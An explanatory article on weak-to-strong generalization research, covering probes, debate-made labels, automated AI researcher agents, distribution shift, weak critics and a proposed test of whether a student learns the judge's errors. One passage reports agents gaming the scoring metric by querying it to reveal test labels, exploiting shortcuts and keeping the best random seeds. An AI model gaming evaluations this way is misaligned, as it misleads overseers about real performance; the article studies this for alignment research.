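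A few correct labels may be more useful after a strong model has trained on weak ones. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the student's internal representations. Its accuracy averaged 72 percent before the student trained on weak labels and 78 percent afterwards. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on weak labels evidently made the right distinction easier to find in the representations, even though the student's own answers still contained some of the supervisor's errors.

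### Improving the labels with debate

A developer can also try to improve the labels before training the strong model on them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers. Four 7-billion-parameter models learned to label examples using these arguments, and the larger model then trained on the average of their labels.

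| Task | Weak model | Student, ordinary labels | Student, labels made with debate | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44% | 76% |
| Human preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35% | 70% |

The gain on science questions is modest but plausible. On human preferences, all the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even the one trained on correct labels had learned almost nothing. The PGR of 70 percent there reflects a gain of only 1.4 points. The weak models were also half the size of the strong one, a small gap compared with those in the GPT-4 experiments.

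### Automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents could search for better training methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned this search to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

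Several of the agents' best methods rely heavily on what the student already represents. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, uses a probe to find a direction in the student's internal states that gives opposite answers when the two chat responses swap places. It uses the weak labels to determine which end of that direction means "better", then gives less weight to training examples where the probe and the weak label disagree.

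Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its label with the student's own estimate. Suppose the student gives the first response an 80 percent chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers the second. If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time on such examples, the combined chance that the first is better is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 percent, so the method still favors it. If the supervisor is right 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 31 percent.

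The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied on the answers the student gave before training, which were poor for code.

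In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training systems, the method that estimates the supervisor's reliability raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that their way of eliciting these preferences was too simple. They tried only one method, so the result doesn't rule out success with large models, but the PGR of 0.97 comes only from two small ones.

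The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model had written them. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions and get a PGR score as often as they liked. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others kept whichever random seed scored best and built the next model on it.

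Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found, but unlimited scoring also let the agents adjust legitimate methods to the test data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The result on mathematics is better evidence that the best method does more than fit one test. But the search depended on a score calculated from correct labels, and a developer who wants a judge of research plans or ethical questions may have no such score. Agents that cheat even when the score is good would probably do worse with an unreliable one.

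### Unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labeled examples much like the ones it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had it label unfamiliar ones, which they made by adding 19 kinds of corruption to a standard set of photographs. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

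The student gained little on more realistic changes either. On images from new camera locations, hospitals and time periods, the supervisor averaged 45.6 percent, the student 46.8 percent and the ceiling model 81.2 percent. The average PGR was 1.8 percent, compared with about 61 percent on ordinary photographs.

Having a supervisor label unfamiliar data affected the results less for text. When the supervisor had learned from comparisons of helpfulness and then labeled comparisons of harmlessness, the student had a PGR of about 22 percent, as judged by GPT-4o, almost the same as when the supervisor had learned about harmlessness directly. However, the students in the unfamiliar setting had three times as many examples.

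Jeon and colleagues also let the student learn how much to trust each of three supervisors, which raised the PGR to 59 percent. In the image tests, the student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels. This would help a developer whose judges fail on different cases, but it would not help with a mistake that all the judges share.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a later stage, in which a finished reward model is applied to a new preference dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student in the ordinary way on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The table shows the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points.

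| Training dataset | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 4.59 | 3.13 | 4.98 |
| UltraFeedback | 5.79 | 0.60 | 1.74 |

In four of the six transfers in the table, the student's lead over its supervisor is larger on the new dataset than on the training dataset. The lead can grow even when the student becomes less accurate, because the supervisor's accuracy can fall further. Le and colleagues stress that success on the training dataset doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, and the student trained on UltraFeedback loses most of its lead on Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen student did worse than the Llama one. After training on HelpSteer3, it was 3 points less accurate than its supervisor on that dataset and had almost no lead on the other two.

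Weak labels also caused little of the loss on new datasets. Ordinary students scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels for the new dataset. Weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 of those points, and the rest would have remained even if the original dataset's labels had been correct. People seem to mean different things by "helpful" in different datasets, and a model doesn't learn one definition from better labels for another.

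The researchers' remedy penalizes the student for moving its internal representations too far from those it had after pretraining. This raised the UltraFeedback student's lead on Anthropic Helpful from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but left the HelpSteer3-trained Qwen student 2.6 points behind its supervisor there. Their results also show that PGR can be misleading when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. In one setting, the supervisor was less than 0.1 points below it, so a gain of 0.82 points gave a PGR of about 1,000 percent.

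### Critiques in place of labels

A supervisor that can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it ignores a condition in the problem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticize a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The strong model solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself and 45 after a critique. The critic could solve only 40 percent of the problems, so using its answers as labels would have taught the strong model many mistakes. A bad critique does less damage because the strong model can ignore it.

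A gain of two problems could easily be chance. The improvement was larger on a test of following detailed instructions, where the strong model's success rate rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. But a second attempt can help by itself, and the researchers did not test how much the strong model improved when it revised its answer without a critique. With 16 attempts at each task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8 percent of tasks without critiques and 90.8 percent with them. The figure was still 88.0 percent when the researchers chose critiques that had made a correct answer wrong, where they could find one. On science questions, however, such critiques removed the whole benefit, so the content of the critiques did matter there.

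Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have after a critique. Its average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 but ended at 39.3. They trained only on critiques that led to a correct revised answer, which required knowing the correct answers. The method shows how a weak critic can help a strong model when someone else can recognize a good result. For a business plan or an ethical question, a developer would need another way to discard misleading critiques.

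### What is good, or what the judge would say

A strong model trained on a weak judge's verdicts about plans might learn which plans are good, or it might learn which plans this judge would accept. In the second case, it would be like the reporter that gives the answer a person would believe about the diamond.

Some of the language tasks in the GPT-4 experiments involved ethical judgments, such as deciding whether an excuse is valid. The students generally came closer to the correct labels than their supervisors did, which is some reason for optimism. But those labels were human judgments, and the students' pretraining data included a great deal of human writing about similar questions. The experiments can therefore show that a strong model recovers common moral judgments from a weak supervisor's flawed labels, but not that it would correct a mistake that most people make.

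A strong model trained on a weak judge's labels can learn what is good or learn what the judge would usually say. If the judge's misreadings are random, both lessons lead to the same answer. If the judge consistently misses slow harms or cares too little about people who aren't customers, the lessons lead to different answers, and the labels then train the model toward what the judge would say.

A few consistent errors could be enough for a student model to treat its labels as describing what the judge would say rather than what is good. Suppose the student initially assigns odds of 99 to 1 that the labels describe what is good, and a 95 percent chance that each label matches whichever explanation is true. Labels that both explanations predict leave the odds unchanged. Each mistake that the student could have predicted from its information about the judge multiplies the odds in favor of the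 judge explanation by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. After two such mistakes, the odds are 361 to 99 that the labels describe what the judge would say.

Neural networks don't weigh explanations this neatly, and in practice the larger students copied fewer errors. But Burns and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because those students weren't pretrained to imitate small models. A future model will have been trained on enormous amounts of human opinion, and may very easily predict a human-like judge's errors. Yue and Vance's training runs fit this concern, since only the judge's consistent mistakes spread to new questions.

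A judge's consistent errors can come from its forecasts or its values, and a good student should treat these differently. If the judge accepts a smaller integer type because it doesn't foresee that the order numbers will run out, a student with more foresight could learn that the judge penalizes outages and reject the plan. If the judge predicts that an agent will read customers' private messages and still approves, better foresight won't help. The student would have to get its objection from pretraining, and the labels would be evidence against it.

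None of these experiments separates the two kinds of error, but a developer could separate them using plans that the judge rates incorrectly. The judge rates each plan as usual, then again after being told the consequences. A panel of trusted people who know the consequences also rates each plan.

| Plan | Judge | Judge told the consequences | Trusted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order numbers run out after fourteen months | Accept | Reject | Reject |
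| Agent reads private messages to save ten minutes | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The student trains only on the judge's first verdicts and then rates new plans of both kinds. If it accepts both kinds, it has learned to predict the judge. If it rejects the first kind and accepts the second, it has learned the judge's values and added its own foresight. If it rejects both kinds, its verdicts match what the trusted people consider good.

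The developer should also record the strong model's verdicts before training, because a student that rejected both plans from the start may have learned nothing from the labels. A second student should train on labels with the same number of errors, placed at random. If it does much better than the first, the pattern of the errors is causing the harm, rather than their number. A third student could first read thousands of the judge's past verdicts, to test whether knowing the judge well makes its mistakes easier to copy.

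A method based on consistency, like the agents' probe, needs this test as much as ordinary training does, because a model that perfectly predicts a biased judge can also be consistent, giving opposite answers when two responses swap places.

The result will depend on the panel of trusted people. If they share one of the judge's moral blind spots, the experiment will count the student's correct judgments there as errors.
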